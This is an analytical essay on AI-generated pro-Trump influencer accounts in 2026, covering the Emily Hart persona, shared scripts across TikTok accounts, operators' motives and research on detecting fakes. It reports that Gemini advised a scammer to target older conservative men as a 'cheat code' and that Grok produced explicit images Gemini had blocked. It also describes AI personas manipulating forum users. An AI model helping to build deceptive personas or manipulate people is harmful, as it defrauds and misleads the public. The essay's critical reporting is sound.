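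It is unclear whether the operator broke the law. In Military.com's article *AI MAGA Influencer, Service Member Scams Fuel 'Digital Stolen Valor' Rise* (2026), a Pentagon official said that impersonating a member of the armed forces violates federal law, and referred further questions to the FBI. But the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez*, a case about a man who falsely claimed to have received the Medal of Honor, that the Constitution protects some lies about military service. Eugene Volokh, an emeritus law professor at UCLA, said that this protection generally covers false claims made only for fame or influence, but does not cover knowing, material lies told to get money.

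On that reading, attracting Foster's million followers was not an offence, but collecting tips through her account might be. A prosecutor would first have to find the operator, then show that the lie mattered to the people who paid. The second step would be harder for payments on Fanvue, where the label told them she was AI.

Other operators used invented soldiers without sexual content. *Social media clips of crying U.S. soldiers may be AI-generated* (Tuquero, 2026) found 11 accounts on TikTok, Facebook and YouTube that mostly posted AI-made service members weeping, freezing or mourning a friend. Together, the accounts had more than 174,000 followers and 29.6 million views. One shivering woman told her parents not to worry, said she was helping to make America great again, and asked whether she had earned a follow. Another asked her father to tap the red plus on her profile, the button for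 following her.

The selling on these accounts was often clumsy. One soldier cried while promoting a "shop link" that did not exist. A Facebook page called Brave Marine led to job listings for a maritime company, on a website registered with a phone number that had appeared in earlier fraud campaigns. Many accounts sold nothing, and Facebook said the pages it removed were not earning money from the platform. They may have been collecting followers to use later, roughly the sequence Daniel Schiff described to Tuquero.

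### The student behind the nurse

Sam, who created Emily Hart, was in the final year of a long medical degree. He wanted money for travel, protein powder and a hoped-for move to the United States. He told KQED that student jobs in India paid about a dollar an hour, so working four hours a day would earn him roughly $100 a month. He had already tried online fitness coaching, selling study notes, and making AI clips of the video game Roblox for YouTube.

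Then he noticed an AI-generated blonde soldier on Instagram who posted pictures with Trump and had an enormous following. He did not name her in the interview, but the description fits Foster, whose account was growing fast in the weeks before he launched Hart in January. If the soldier was Foster, Hart was a copy of her, made within about two months by a stranger on another continent.

His first copy was an Indian woman. He could not get Gemini to make her look real, and he decided that Indian men would not spend money as Americans do. An ordinary attractive American did no better. By his account, the idea of turning to politics then came from Gemini.

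Ej Dickson, who broke the story in WIRED on 21 April, saw a transcript that Sam provided. The Independent's *Medical student from India who created AI conservative influencer* (2026) quotes Gemini's warning that a generic "hot girl" would be "competing with a million other models". Gemini recommended the "MAGA/conservative niche". ThePrint's *How an Indian med student made MAGA dream girl Emily Hart* (2026) reports that the transcript called this niche a "cheat code", saying older conservative men in the US often had more disposable income and were more loyal. The published extracts give no evidence for either claim.

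Google responded that Sam had asked how to reach an audience with particular political beliefs, and Gemini had answered that question. That is fair if he brought up politics first. The Independent reports that he gave Gemini some options and it picked the conservative one, which would make the idea partly his. He also told KQED that his first four or five private messages as Hart came from Trump supporters in their sixties and seventies, while the account was still fairly generic. With those messages and a successful rival to copy, he might well have decided to target Trump supporters without Gemini.

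ThePrint, citing Dickson's posts on X, reports that Sam fed a photograph of the actress Sydney Sweeney into an AI tool to help create Hart's face. Dickson thought the result looked a little like Jennifer Lawrence.

### Half an hour a day

Sam told WIRED that once Hart existed, the work took 30 to 50 minutes a day. He chose a scene, such as the shooting range or the frozen lake, added the usual cap and sunglasses to hide the image faults, and wrote a caption about religion, guns, abortion or immigration. He had studied how Trump supporters talk online, but he believed none of what he wrote.

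Sam called the captions rage bait. One offered readers a reason to unfollow her and then declared that Christ was king, abortion was murder and "all illegals must be deported". Instagram's software counted both supporters' praise and opponents' arguments as engagement. Sam described this as "a win-win situation" in The Daily Beast's *Scammer Dupes ‘Dumb’ MAGA Men With AI Model*.

Sam adapted a TikTok trend in which a person appears in frumpy clothes and, when the beat drops, the video cuts to the same person dressed up. His clips cut instead to a swimsuit picture that appeared for a split second, too briefly to see properly, so that viewers would replay the clip.

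By Sam's figures, the trick multiplied a clip's views at least 33 times. Even if Instagram counted every replay as a new view, six viewings per person would explain only a sixfold rise, so most of the increase must have come from Instagram's software showing the clip to more people, as the trick was meant to make it do. But Sam did not run a controlled test. The swimsuit itself may have raised views, and he may have remembered mainly the clips that did well.

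### How much he earned

Nearly all the figures for Hart are Sam's own, and they aren't very consistent. He told KQED that he got 20 million views in the week he passed 14,000 followers. He told WIRED, as quoted in DT Next's *Aspiring Indian doctor scams MAGA fans with 'hot' model influencer*, that every reel was getting three, five or ten million views. Those claims are roughly compatible, since 20 million views in a week is nearly three million a day. But he also gave a figure of 10,000 to 50,000 views for his replay clips, which someone used to millions would hardly boast about. That figure may come from his first weeks, before the account became popular.

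ThePrint also cited a sceptic on X who said the account had 3,800 followers and a few hundred likes per post. Instagram had removed Hart's account two months earlier, so this person may have been looking at her Facebook page. Most reports say she gained more than 10,000 Instagram followers within a month. That figure is plausible, and it is about a hundredth of Foster's total.

The money came from subscriptions and tips on Fanvue, and from T-shirts with slogans such as "PTSD: Pretty Tired of Stupid Democrats". Gemini blocks requests for explicit pictures, so Sam made those with Grok, an AI model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Subscribers tipped $10 or $20 for a reply to a message, which astonished Sam because he had never seen anyone tip in India. Fanvue also has a feature that writes replies based on earlier chats, so a man who paid to talk to Hart might be getting automated messages rather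 than ones Sam wrote.

Several newspapers reported that the student behind Hart earned thousands of dollars every month. But Hart's Instagram account opened in January and was gone in February, so a regular monthly income seems unlikely. The Daily Dot (2026) quotes Dickson's summary that he made "just a few grand". This is probably the best estimate, though it too must rest largely on what he told her. The sum is small for a famous fraud, but $3,000 would be two and a half years' pay from the part-time job he had turned down.

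Hart's creator also found the work less pleasant than he expected. Men sent him sexual pictures and videos of themselves, and some wrote about their loneliness, their unhappy marriages or a parent who had died. Dickson thought the creator felt guilty once he saw the men as individuals with troubles rather than as the gullible audience he had imagined. He says he told paying subscribers that Hart was artificial. He also told WIRED that he had no regrets and did not feel he was scamming anyone, though his feelings may have varied from week to week.

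Instagram banned Hart in February for "fraudulent" activity, well before WIRED exposed her in April. Her Facebook page lasted until about then. Several reports blame Instagram for not enforcing its rule on AI labels, but according to Meta's statement in The Independent, the rule requires users to label photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio. Sam mostly posted stills, which that wording does not clearly cover. Meta says it also adds labels itself when it detects AI content. One way to detect it is to read the origin information stored in a picture's file, but Fast Company Middle East's *AI labels were supposed to help users spot fakes* points out that social networks often remove this information.

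### The liberal persona that failed

While Hart was doing well, Sam created a similar persona aimed at Democrats, a young woman with dyed red hair and a nose ring who posted selfies with a coffee cup in Bushwick, a fashionable part of Brooklyn. Commenters called her AI slop, and few other people interacted with her posts. Sam concluded, in cruder terms, that Democrats could recognise AI but Trump supporters could not.

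This was a single attempt by one man, and the two women he created had little in common. Dickson found the liberal persona generic and less developed than Hart, who had a job, a home town, hobbies and a favourite beer. The liberal persona also seems to have lacked inflammatory captions like Hart's. Since Sam credited those captions with much of Hart's reach, their absence alone might explain the failure.

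Of the four personas he is known to have tried, only one succeeded. Two of the failures, the Indian woman and the generic American, were not aimed at Democrats. With that record, a fifth persona might have failed whatever her politics. A proper test would need many accounts on each side, with equal effort and equally provocative captions, and nobody appears to have run one.

### Why Trump supporters?

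Still, Foster and Hart were not the only ones. The Post also found AI-made truckers and police officers who supported Trump. Several explanations for why operators targeted Trump supporters do not assume that this audience is easy to fool.

Valerie Wirtschafter, who studies technology and democracy at the Brookings Institution, suggested scarcity as an explanation. In IBTimes UK's *Indian Student Behind Top MAGA Influencer Emily Hart Admits She's AI* (2026), she noted that American women aged 18 to 29 lean heavily liberal, so a young woman who loves Trump stands out. A conservative man who would like to meet one has fewer real ones to follow. The red-haired woman in Bushwick, by contrast, was competing with thousands of real women much like her.

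Dickson pointed to the strong visual identity of Trump's movement, with its red cap, flag and pickup truck. Progressives have nothing as recognisable. These symbols let a foreign operator signal a persona's politics in one picture without knowing much about those politics. They may also suit image generators, since a red cap is easier to depict than a position on housing policy.

Age may matter more than party. Sam's first admirers were men in their sixties and seventies, and Dickson suspected that his audience was less familiar with the technology than progressives are. If age is the reason, an AI-made woman aimed at elderly Democrats might also do well. Sam, however, aimed his liberal persona at people who spend all day online. And conservatives on Free Republic recognized Foster as a fake from her name tape.

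Two or three customers wrote to Sam that they thought Hart was AI but would support her anyway because she supported Trump. Dickson thinks men were paying for intimacy with someone who agreed with everything they believed, and were willing to suspend disbelief to get it. That desire is hardly limited to one party. Dickson's explanation seems right for the paying subscribers, whom Sam says he told that Hart was AI. It is less convincing for the much larger number who only liked her posts on Instagram, where nobody had told them.

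Trump was also useful to operators because he was in office and constantly in the news. Every summit or military strike gave them a new scene for their female personas. Liberal personas had no sitting president from their own side to appear with.

The simplest explanation may be imitation. Sam chose his subject after seeing a pro-Trump soldier succeed, and when he asked Gemini, it recommended the same audience. Others could also see Foster's million followers, and Gemini may have given them similar advice. Once a few such accounts had done well, operators had good reason to make more of them and little reason to try liberal audiences. The hundreds of pro-Trump accounts that the Times had found on TikTok by April could therefore be due as much to copying as to anything about their followers.

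## April 2026: the count of pro-Trump AI accounts

The New York Times published its findings online on 17 April 2026 and in print the next day. The reporter, Tiffany Hsu, compiled the results of three searches by different people on different platforms.

| Finder | Platforms | Accounts | Period of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times reporters | TikTok | At least 304 | January to April 2026 |
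| GRAIL | TikTok, Instagram and Facebook | About a dozen | Not published |
| Eric Nelson of Alethea | YouTube | Nine | Not published |

The three counts add up to about 325 accounts if they don't overlap, and they probably don't, since the Times wrote of "another dozen" and "another nine". The Times's own search found about 94% of the total. GRAIL found less than 4%, but its dozen include the only accounts from Instagram and Facebook.

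The figures depend on where people looked, so they can't show which platform had the most AI influencers. The Times followed TikTok for about three months, but neither GRAIL nor Nelson has said how long they searched, which makes their counts hard to compare with the Times's. The 304 is a running total that includes some accounts that had disappeared by April. The Times counted accounts "sharing" AI-made pro-Trump posts, which could include people who only reposted someone else's clip.

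Later summaries made the counts slightly less clear. Alethea says in its statement that it found "several" YouTube accounts and calls them an addition to a "network", though nobody has shown that their operators also ran the TikTok accounts. The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms* gives the invented soldier Jessica Foster and the TikTok account @perezfernandaus as examples. The Times mentions Foster only as a case that The Washington Post had examined, so she is probably in none of the three counts. The 11 accounts of weeping AI soldiers that Tuquero reported for PolitiFact one day earlier can't safely be added either, because most of that search covered the same platforms and some of the 11 may already be among the Times's 304 or Nelson's nine.

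### What GRAIL has said about its dozen

GRAIL does not appear to have published the names of its dozen accounts, the dates of the search, the search terms, or its criteria for deciding that a persona was artificial or pro-Trump. Schiff's *Curriculum Vitae*, dated 29 April, lists 32 journal articles and many talks, none of which appears to be about AI influencers. This is not very surprising, because the accounts were new and academic papers usually take months.

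The Times did not publish a list of its 304 accounts either, or explain how its reporters decided that each was AI-made. But TikTok, which has access to the login records, reviewed all 304 and called the people behind them spammers, so it at least agreed that they were not ordinary Trump supporters. No one has reported a similar review of GRAIL's dozen accounts.

Daniel Schiff came closest to describing what the lab looks for when he told Tuquero that many of the soldier accounts were "relatively new" and posted in "fairly uniform patterns". These signs are useful but not enough to identify a fake, since a real person who joined TikTok in January and films herself in the same truck every day would match both. The lab's researchers presumably also looked at the faces and the writing, as they do for the deepfake database.

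People sometimes confuse that database with the account search. According to *AI images of people*, a Guardian article about invented soldiers, the lab had catalogued more than 1,000 English-language posts since the start of 2025. Counting each post as an influencer account would overstate the number of accounts GRAIL found by a factor of about 80.

Many retellings of the story describe glamorous young women who adore Trump. For GRAIL's accounts, the only known basis for this is one sentence from Utah Public Radio, which reported on 14 May that the "majority" feature good-looking AI influencers who promote Trump and attack the radical left. The station gave no number, so if the lab still had twelve accounts, the majority could be seven to eleven of them.

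It is also unclear whether the remaining accounts showed plain-looking Trump supporters, attractive people who never attacked the left, or personas with other politics. The Times presented the whole dozen as additions to its pro-Trump count, which makes the first two possibilities more likely. But the lab may have found more accounts in the four weeks between the two reports, and AFP wrote in May that the lab had tracked "numerous" ones. "Mostly attractive and pro-Trump" is a reasonable description of the dozen, but confirming it would require a breakdown by appearance and party.

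The personas on TikTok included men and a woman in a wheelchair, as well as the blondes in swimsuits that drew coverage. The Rickey Smiley Morning Show's *A.I.-Generated Fake Influencers Are Pushing Pro-Trump Messaging* describes three Black personas: a woman in military uniform, a man in work clothes and an older woman. Nobody has published how common each type was.

### Shared scripts and shared mistakes

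All three of those Black personas delivered the same line. They complain that the left thinks Republicans are divided, then bet, "I can get a Trump supporter from every state to comment." The bet is engagement bait, since a viewer in Idaho who sees no comment from Idaho has a reason to write one.

The Times found several more similar scripts. A blonde at a racetrack, a brunette at a stadium and a redhead at a basketball court, each with a group of women, all told viewers, "If you support Trump, you just made a friend." During one week in spring, ten accounts posted videos of women in military fatigues who recited a line about being offended, with the same odd pauses, then asked viewers to follow them.

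The written text is better evidence of a link than the speeches. All three "made a friend" clips had the caption "I'm new here and love God, America,and Trump!!", with the space missing after the second comma. Two people are much less likely to make the same typing error independently than to think of the same line, so somebody almost certainly copied and pasted the caption. At least 13 accounts also had biographies that began "Republican&Proud Of you support Trump", where "Of" is presumably a mistake for "If".

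Characters and profile pictures also recurred across accounts. A blonde woman in braids and a billowy dress, shown on a farm at sunset, appeared on more than one account, and so did the woman in the wheelchair. Some of the accounts followed each other, but real people who don't know each other do this too, especially if they have promised to follow back anyone who voted for Trump.

Most of the accounts claimed to belong to people in various American states, but their English was often poor. Captions praised the "presidont" and promised to be "sharing you the truth". A phrase such as "follow me first if like my live" looks more like translation than hasty typing, which suggests that at least some of the writers were not native speakers. However, native speakers also make typing errors, and an American could have copied a foreigner's caption without correcting it. The errors also don't show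 where the writers lived or who, if anyone, was paying them.

The number of operators is hard to estimate from these clusters. The 13 accounts with the faulty biography are about 4% of the 304, and the ten with the line about offence are about 3%. The Times says that "many" accounts were clearly linked but doesn't give a number or say whether the clusters overlapped. If each operator had ten accounts, about thirty people could have run all 304. A single marketing firm might also have run them all, or a few hundred people might have copied from each other.

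### A face that changed six times

The Times started following the account of the brunette whose appearance kept changing in early February, just after its first post. By mid-April the account had 37 videos, or roughly one every two days. If each of her six changes produced a new look, there were seven versions of her, with an average of about five videos each.

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff suggested to the Times that some operators might be making tiny changes to their avatars to reach particular audiences. The operator of this account could have tried a brunette for a week, compared her views with a blonde's, and kept whichever did better. Advertisers often run tests like this, and one with a generated face would cost little.

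However, a careless operator would produce much the same record. Someone who forgot to give the software the earlier picture would accidentally get a slightly different woman. A change from brown eyes to blue seems too large for that, but the operator may have grown bored or borrowed a clip from another account. If each new look followed a drop in views, the operator was probably testing, but the Times didn't report the views of the separate videos.

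A single account that changes faces is also an odd way to target different audiences, because the same followers see all the faces. An operator who wanted to reach people who prefer brunettes and people who prefer blondes separately would do better with two accounts. Jackson Schiff's suggestion better fits the clusters, in which different accounts use different faces to deliver the same script.

### The avatar that Trump reposted

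At least one of the avatars, a platinum blonde on TikTok, reached the president. The avatar switched from a foreign accent to an American one the day after its first posts, on 15 January, and had more than 51,000 followers by April.

The Times does not say when Trump shared her video, but other reports probably give the date. On the night of Wednesday 28 January, he posted 56 times in one hour on his social network, Truth Social. According to The Daily Beast's *Newsom Mocks Trump, 79, Over Utterly Deranged Posting Spree* (2026), one post was an AI-generated video of a blonde newscaster. She claimed that California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, was being "pushed to resign" because his office had laundered drug money with Mexican cartels. The Daily Beast does not name the account the video came from, but the hair, the target and the accusation of corruption match the avatar that the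 Times and AFP describe, so this is very likely the same video.

If so, Trump reposted the clip to his 11.6 million followers 13 days after an anonymous operator published her first post, which was in the wrong accent. It is not known how Trump or his staff found the clip. It is also unclear how much the repost helped her, because there is no public record of her follower count before it.

Newsom's office replied on X that the governor "is not Pablo Escobar". It also responded to a second AI-generated clip from the same hour, which claimed that Walmart was closing 85% of its Californian stores because of a $22 minimum wage. The state's minimum wage was $16.90, and Newsom's office said all 303 stores were open. IBTimes UK's *Trump Posts 56 Times in One Hour, Targeting Newsom With False Claims* (2026) reports that fact-checkers and the companies involved quickly rejected the claims. In *The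 AI 'news' accounts hyping a blue-state dystopia*, Tani (2026) later traced the Walmart story to the YouTube channel @MeganWright62, which mostly posted AI-made videos about shops and teachers fleeing California.

Unlike most of the clips that the Times described, which had lines such as "You just made a friend," the blonde's video makes a factual claim. Its story about the cartels falsely accuses a likely 2028 presidential candidate of a crime. An operator might post both kinds of video for the same reason, since scandal attracts viewers at least as well as friendliness, but the false accusation could do more damage. The repost also gave it an audience that the avatar could not have reached through her own followers.

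The change of accent shows that somebody was paying attention. The operator may have used a recording of their own voice or picked the wrong synthetic one, then noticed that it didn't fit a patriotic American persona. A foreign agent and a student selling T-shirts would both want to correct that, so the change doesn't show which kind of operator ran the account.

### Reach and cost

Several accounts had more than 35,000 followers by April, and some posts had more than half a million views. These figures cover only the most successful accounts and posts. The Times did not publish a total, an average or a median, so the typical account's reach is unknown.

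In PolitiFact's separate set of soldier accounts, Tuquero found that average views per video ranged from 628 on one account to 465,127 on another, about 740 times as many. If views varied as widely among the Times's accounts, a small number of them had most of the audience.

Bots may also have inflated the figures. The researchers the Times consulted accepted this but thought the comments showed that many users took the avatars for real people. The comments are decent evidence that some viewers were fooled, but they can't show what share were, because people who recognise a fake often scroll past without commenting.

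Zuhair Lakhani, who sells synthetic influencers, estimates that each post costs $1 to $3. At that rate, the 37 videos with the changing brunette would have cost $37 to $111 over about ten weeks. A single $500 sale at the artwork shop that AFP found through another persona's profile would bring in more than four times the higher figure.

If each of the 304 TikTok accounts had posted 37 videos, they would have made 11,248 videos for roughly $11,000 to $34,000. This is only an illustration, since nobody has published the number of posts per account, and Lakhani's estimate may leave out the operators' time and the phones. *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (Walker, 2026), by a Truthout journalist who is not GRAIL's Christina Walker, reports that total for the 2026 election cycle. Even at $34,000, the TikTok videos would have cost about a fortieth of one per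 cent of that.

The cost does not help identify the operators, because a political group or a hobbyist with a credit card could easily afford hundreds of accounts. Lakhani's company, Doublespeed, says one person can now do the work of a 30-person team for a tenth of the team's $40,000 cost.

### Spam or a campaign?

TikTok told the Times that it had carefully reviewed the 304 accounts and found "zero indication of covert influence operations". It said that the operators were seeking engagement and that it was removing the accounts.

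The contents of many accounts suggest that spammers ran them rather than political campaigns. Some looked like romance scams, and others sold hair-removal cream or tours of China. Between political posts, operators published AI-made material about sport, religion and entertainment. A political campaign would have no obvious reason to advertise hair-removal cream, but a spammer would sell whatever the audience might buy.

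Trump was not on the ballot in 2026, and control of Congress depended on a few dozen contests, but none of the clips the Times described names a House or Senate candidate. The avatars talked about Trump, Iran, abortion and the singer Bad Bunny. These subjects can draw comments from all over the country, but they are poorly suited to winning a single district, such as one in Arizona.

*Digital Yard Signs*, a Clemson University report from September 2024, describes 686 accounts on X that look much more like a campaign. They used AI to write posts supporting particular candidates. The accounts only replied to other people's posts, typically got a few dozen views, and did not respond when anyone answered them. A spammer would have no use for them, because they hardly gained an audience and had nothing to sell it. Whoever ran them apparently wanted the political messages to appear under certain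 conversations and did not much care about followers.

The TikTok accounts constantly begged for followers, which makes spam the better explanation for most of them, but TikTok's finding is not conclusive. The company published no evidence for it. TikTok also has an interest in calling the accounts spam, since every platform admits to having spam, while a covert operation on TikTok before an American election would bring hearings and news coverage. And it reviewed only the 304 accounts on its own platform, so its finding does not cover Nelson's nine or the accounts GRAIL found on Instagram and Facebook.

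TikTok can see which devices and connections an operator uses but not necessarily who is paying. *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* (Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley, 2026) mentions street interviews with Michigan voters that bot accounts based in India were paid to post. The login records of such an account might look like those of any other spammer in India. The political customer would appear only in a bank statement or a private message.

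There is a market for this work. Lakhani said that Democrats, Republicans and foreign parties had approached Doublespeed. He said he turned them down, but that other companies were accepting political contracts, which were "bigger and very tempting". He may be exaggerating demand for his own industry, though he gains little by describing customers he refuses to serve.

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that teaches people about AI's capabilities, thought the motive was political. He told the Times that the operators were trying to create "an illusion of a consensus". Hundreds of identical supporters could well have that effect, but this is poor evidence that the operators intended it, because the same avatars would appear if a few dozen spammers had each discovered that Trump supporters leave a lot of comments.

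The shared scripts have the same weakness as evidence. A spammer who finds a line that works will use it again with a new face and a new account. Extra accounts let the spammer keep posting if one is banned, and the new face may help the copy get past software that looks for duplicate videos. A campaign that wants to look like a popular movement needs many faces that agree with each other, and the easiest way to make them is also to reuse one script with different AI-generated women. Even unconnected people can post identical captions, because anyone can copy a successful post or buy a set of ready-made ones.

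All of these operators would use templates, so finding templates does little to show which one runs the accounts. Sadek and Turner had this problem with the AI pundits they collected for Graphika. They found the same personas and video formats on different accounts, and signs that people were making money, but could not confirm that the accounts formed a single network. The paid actors in Semafor's report also appeared in nearly identical videos, which came from a video business.

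Better evidence of an owner's motives would come from what the account posted when politics drew fewer views. An owner who kept posting about a Senate race after the account's views had collapsed probably cared about the race, unlike one who dropped Trump for football when football did better. Somebody would need to save the posts over several months to check this, and TikTok was already removing the accounts when the Times published.

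The Republican National Committee denied any involvement. Its communications director, Zach Parkinson, said that Republican campaigns should use every available tool, including AI, but that "authenticity is still king". The denial is believable because a national party has little to gain from avatars that seek followers among existing Trump supporters. But it covers only the committee, not every candidate, donor and enthusiast.

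Meta and YouTube said less about who was responsible. Meta told the Times that users who break its labelling rule risk penalties, and that AI content can be hard to identify. None of the accounts the Times reviewed had a label. YouTube said it was reviewing the channels and closing those that broke its rules on spam and deceptive practices.

A removal for spam does not establish the operator's motive either. Tani reports that YouTube's spam policy forbids using AI to make large numbers of repetitive videos with minimal changes. An account that did this would break the rule whether it was run by a party's secret contractor or by someone selling products.

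Most of the researchers left the question open, telling the Times that a hired content farm, a foreign operation and an experiment were all possible. Nelson said it was the first time he had seen anything like it. That is a little surprising, because Alethea had earlier exposed a network of AI-assisted bots on X, part of a wider set of more than 1,300 accounts that praised Trump and attacked his opponents. He presumably meant the talking faces, since the politics and the use of AI were not new.

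### Were there liberal versions?

The Times set out to track AI-generated posts that promoted Trump's movement, so its count of 304 pro-Trump accounts can't show what share of all political AI influencers supported him. TikTok's recommendations would have skewed the sample further toward such accounts, because a reporter who watches one pro-Trump avatar to the end is likely to be shown another. Following links between accounts has a similar effect, because it leads from one member of a cluster to the rest.

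The Times added that neither its reporters nor the researchers it consulted had found any similar left-leaning networks, though it didn't say how hard they had looked. A liberal equivalent would have been newsworthy, and both a newspaper and a company that sells threat reports had good reason to mention one. That neither did is moderately good evidence that nothing of the same size was easy to find. It doesn't rule out single accounts, or a network among people whose feeds the researchers never saw.

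AFP reported that the pro-Trump influencers were competing for attention with anti-Trump AI accounts, including a Facebook page that showed the president in grubby clothes on a tricycle and running from a mob with swords. Such pages show that Trump's opponents use generative AI, but they are political cartoons of a real man, and nobody on them pretends to be an ordinary voter. That makes them different from the woman who "just made a friend", whose identity is false.

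Republicans used AI more openly in the campaign. Walker reports that the vast majority of the AI-generated advertisements came from Republican campaigns, which used them to put Democratic opponents in fictional scenes. Tani argues that Democratic candidates are "politically boxed out" of using AI because their own side objects, as it did when Andrew Cuomo ran AI advertisements for mayor of New York. That might explain why Democratic campaigns would not order many avatars. It explains less about anonymous operators abroad, who have no party colleagues to offend and would presumably create socialist avatars if those made money.

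The audience matters more to them. The researchers told the Times that Trump and his circle had prepared conservative voters to accept memes, influencers and deepfakes. Trump also gave operators a practical reason to choose his side when he reposted an avatar less than two weeks old. Emily Hart's creator tried one liberal persona, but its failure is little evidence either way.

A fairer count would start with two sets of new accounts, one following liberal pages and the other conservative pages, and record every AI influencer shown to each set over the same weeks. GRAIL already searches for deepfakes with separate Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning accounts, so it had most of what it needed for such a test. The lab has not said whether it used those accounts to look for AI influencers, or what turned up on the Democratic-leaning ones.

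## April and May 2026: the lab's warnings and the evidence for them

GRAIL's two directors made narrower claims to reporters than that AI influencers would decide the midterms. Their claims are easy to confuse with other people's statements in the same articles.

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff told The New York Times for its 17 April story that voters should expect some of this content on their accounts and that it "might be crafted to be particularly engaging or exciting to them". This warning is so cautious that it is very unlikely to turn out wrong. She also suggested that small changes to an avatar may target particular audiences, but this was a guess about motive.

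In an AFP story of 11 May, Daniel Schiff called politics "a means rather than an end" for many of the accounts. He expected more AI-generated political messaging as the election approached, and thought "financial profit" would be the main reason for creating synthetic influencers. AFP's example was the shop selling MAGA artwork for up to $500. One shop is weak evidence for a claim about "many" accounts, though TikTok's finding of spam is consistent with it.

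He had sounded more alarmed on 28 March about campaign deepfakes of real politicians, such as an advertisement by Senate Republicans' campaign arm in which a lifelike deepfake of James Talarico recited Talarico's old posts. In Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026), he said that damage to the credibility of elections, and the ability to misinform people about candidates, "very much risks being supercharged". The story appeared nearly three weeks before the Times revealed the avatar accounts, so it is not evidence of what he thought about them.

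The boldest claims came from Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who has no known connection with the lab. He told the Times that "flooding the zone" with videos seemed "geared to give a false sense of a majority opinion". He described to AFP a future of "hyper-targeted AI content" that shapes public opinion and becomes harder to detect and control. These threats differ in that flooding shows everyone much the same thing, while targeting shows each group something different. The accounts the Times described, with their copied captions and shared scripts, look much more like flooding.

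The accounts can affect an election only if people see the posts, change their beliefs about a candidate or other voters as a result, and then vote differently or vote when they would have stayed at home. Nobody appears to have tested this whole sequence with invented political supporters. The available experiments mostly concern chatbots, written posts or deepfakes of politicians, and some are more relevant to these accounts than others.

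### Do viewers take the people for real?

In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 American adults 18 short videos each. Half were ordinary footage, and half came from the generators Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants classified 62.5% of the videos correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They mistook AI videos for real ones about as often as they mistook real ones for AI, so roughly three in eight of the AI videos passed as real.

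However, the videos were silent everyday scenes, and a woman who talks to the camera gives viewers more to judge, including her lip movements and accent. On the other hand, the participants knew they were looking for fakes. People usually aren't looking for fakes when they scroll through TikTok, so the same participants might well do worse there.

On average, the participants predicted their own scores almost perfectly, but they overestimated how well they did compared with other people. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI were more overconfident. People who were overconfident in their judgement of individual videos were also more likely to call videos real and more willing to share them.

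How an operator makes a video may also affect whether viewers recognise it as AI-generated. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, found that 87 viewers recognised 43% of clips generated from a written description and 79% of clips made by animating a still picture. Many AI influencers are animated stills, which would make them easier to recognise. But the researchers used only about six clips of each kind and seem to have used a different program for each method, so one weak program could explain the gap.

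The closest test is the third experiment in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026). British participants watched Amelia Palmer, a fictional vegan influencer, confess to eating meat. Some saw an actress perform the script and others saw an AI-generated version of her. Among those given no warning, 83.3% of the people who saw the actress and 87.5% of those who saw the AI version concluded from the video that Palmer had eaten a burger. With fewer than 61 people in each group, those figures are effectively the same.

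This is good evidence that an AI-made speaker can be as believable as a human one, and the researchers made Palmer with 2024 technology. It is weaker evidence that people would think the speaker exists, because the experiment introduced her as an influencer and asked participants to judge her on that basis.

Invented people have passed for real ones in writing outside the laboratory. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines an experiment in which 34 AI-run personas posted more than 1,500 comments in an online debating forum over four months, adapting their replies to each user's apparent age, gender, ethnicity and politics. Moderators and users objected only after the experiment was over. This experiment and the comments under the pro-Trump avatars make it fairly safe to conclude that many people take such personas for real.

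### Do repeated posts look like a majority?

Yoon's remark about false majorities is a claim about the operators' intent, which experiments on viewers can't settle. But it also implies that seeing many similar posts changes how popular people think a view is. Dash, Xu and colleagues tested this with 1,200 Americans in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (2025).

The researchers took messages from two real disinformation campaigns, one claiming that Democrats had stolen the 2020 election and the other spreading conspiracy theories about Covid-19. One group of participants saw posts that repeated a message word for word. A second group saw ChatGPT's paraphrases of the message, and a control group saw other posts. In the first two groups, seven of every ten posts carried the campaign's message.

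People who saw the paraphrased posts thought that more of the public agreed with the campaign's broad claim, with an estimated increase of 1.73 points (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 3.21). The scale was probably something like 0 to 100, because this interval is about eleven times as wide as those for answers on a six-point scale. If so, a feed in which 70% of the posts pushed one message raised perceived public agreement by less than two percentage points.

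Word-for-word repetition had a slightly smaller effect, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero or from the effect of paraphrasing, so the result does not show that varied wording works better. Neither kind of repetition had a significant overall effect on whether people believed the claims.

The pro-Trump accounts fall between the two treatments because they often used identical words with different faces. A new face might hide the copying, as paraphrasing was meant to do. Most people who saw the blonde at the racetrack would also never have seen the redhead at the basketball court, so they would not have noticed the shared wording.

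Dash and colleagues found larger shifts in perceived agreement among Republicans, the audience these accounts address, and among people who knew little about the topic. The finding about Republicans may not apply to these accounts, since both campaigns in the study spread claims that Republicans already found more plausible. The finding about familiarity suggests a small effect for Trump, because nearly all Americans know of him and have some idea whether he is popular.

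Dash and colleagues think their experiment underestimates the danger, since a real campaign can spread its messages over months and repetition works better when it is spaced out. That is a fair point, but the experiment also used feeds that were 70% AI-made Trump supporters, a share hardly anyone sees in a real feed.

Even a successful illusion of consensus might change little beyond people's estimates of public opinion. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* describes an international experiment in which telling people how many of their compatriots believed in climate change did not change most other outcomes. In a follow-up with 219 Brazilians, the message did raise their estimates of public agreement, by 10.8 percentage points. That message was also true and included a figure, which an AI-generated influencer does not offer.

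### Can a fake change opinions without fooling anyone?

Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam and three colleagues tested this with deepfakes of politicians in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). Petrova (2026) reports in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* that they recruited over 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands in 2021 and questioned them three times within a week. The American fake showed the Democrat Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the people who had stormed the Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, attacking immigrants.

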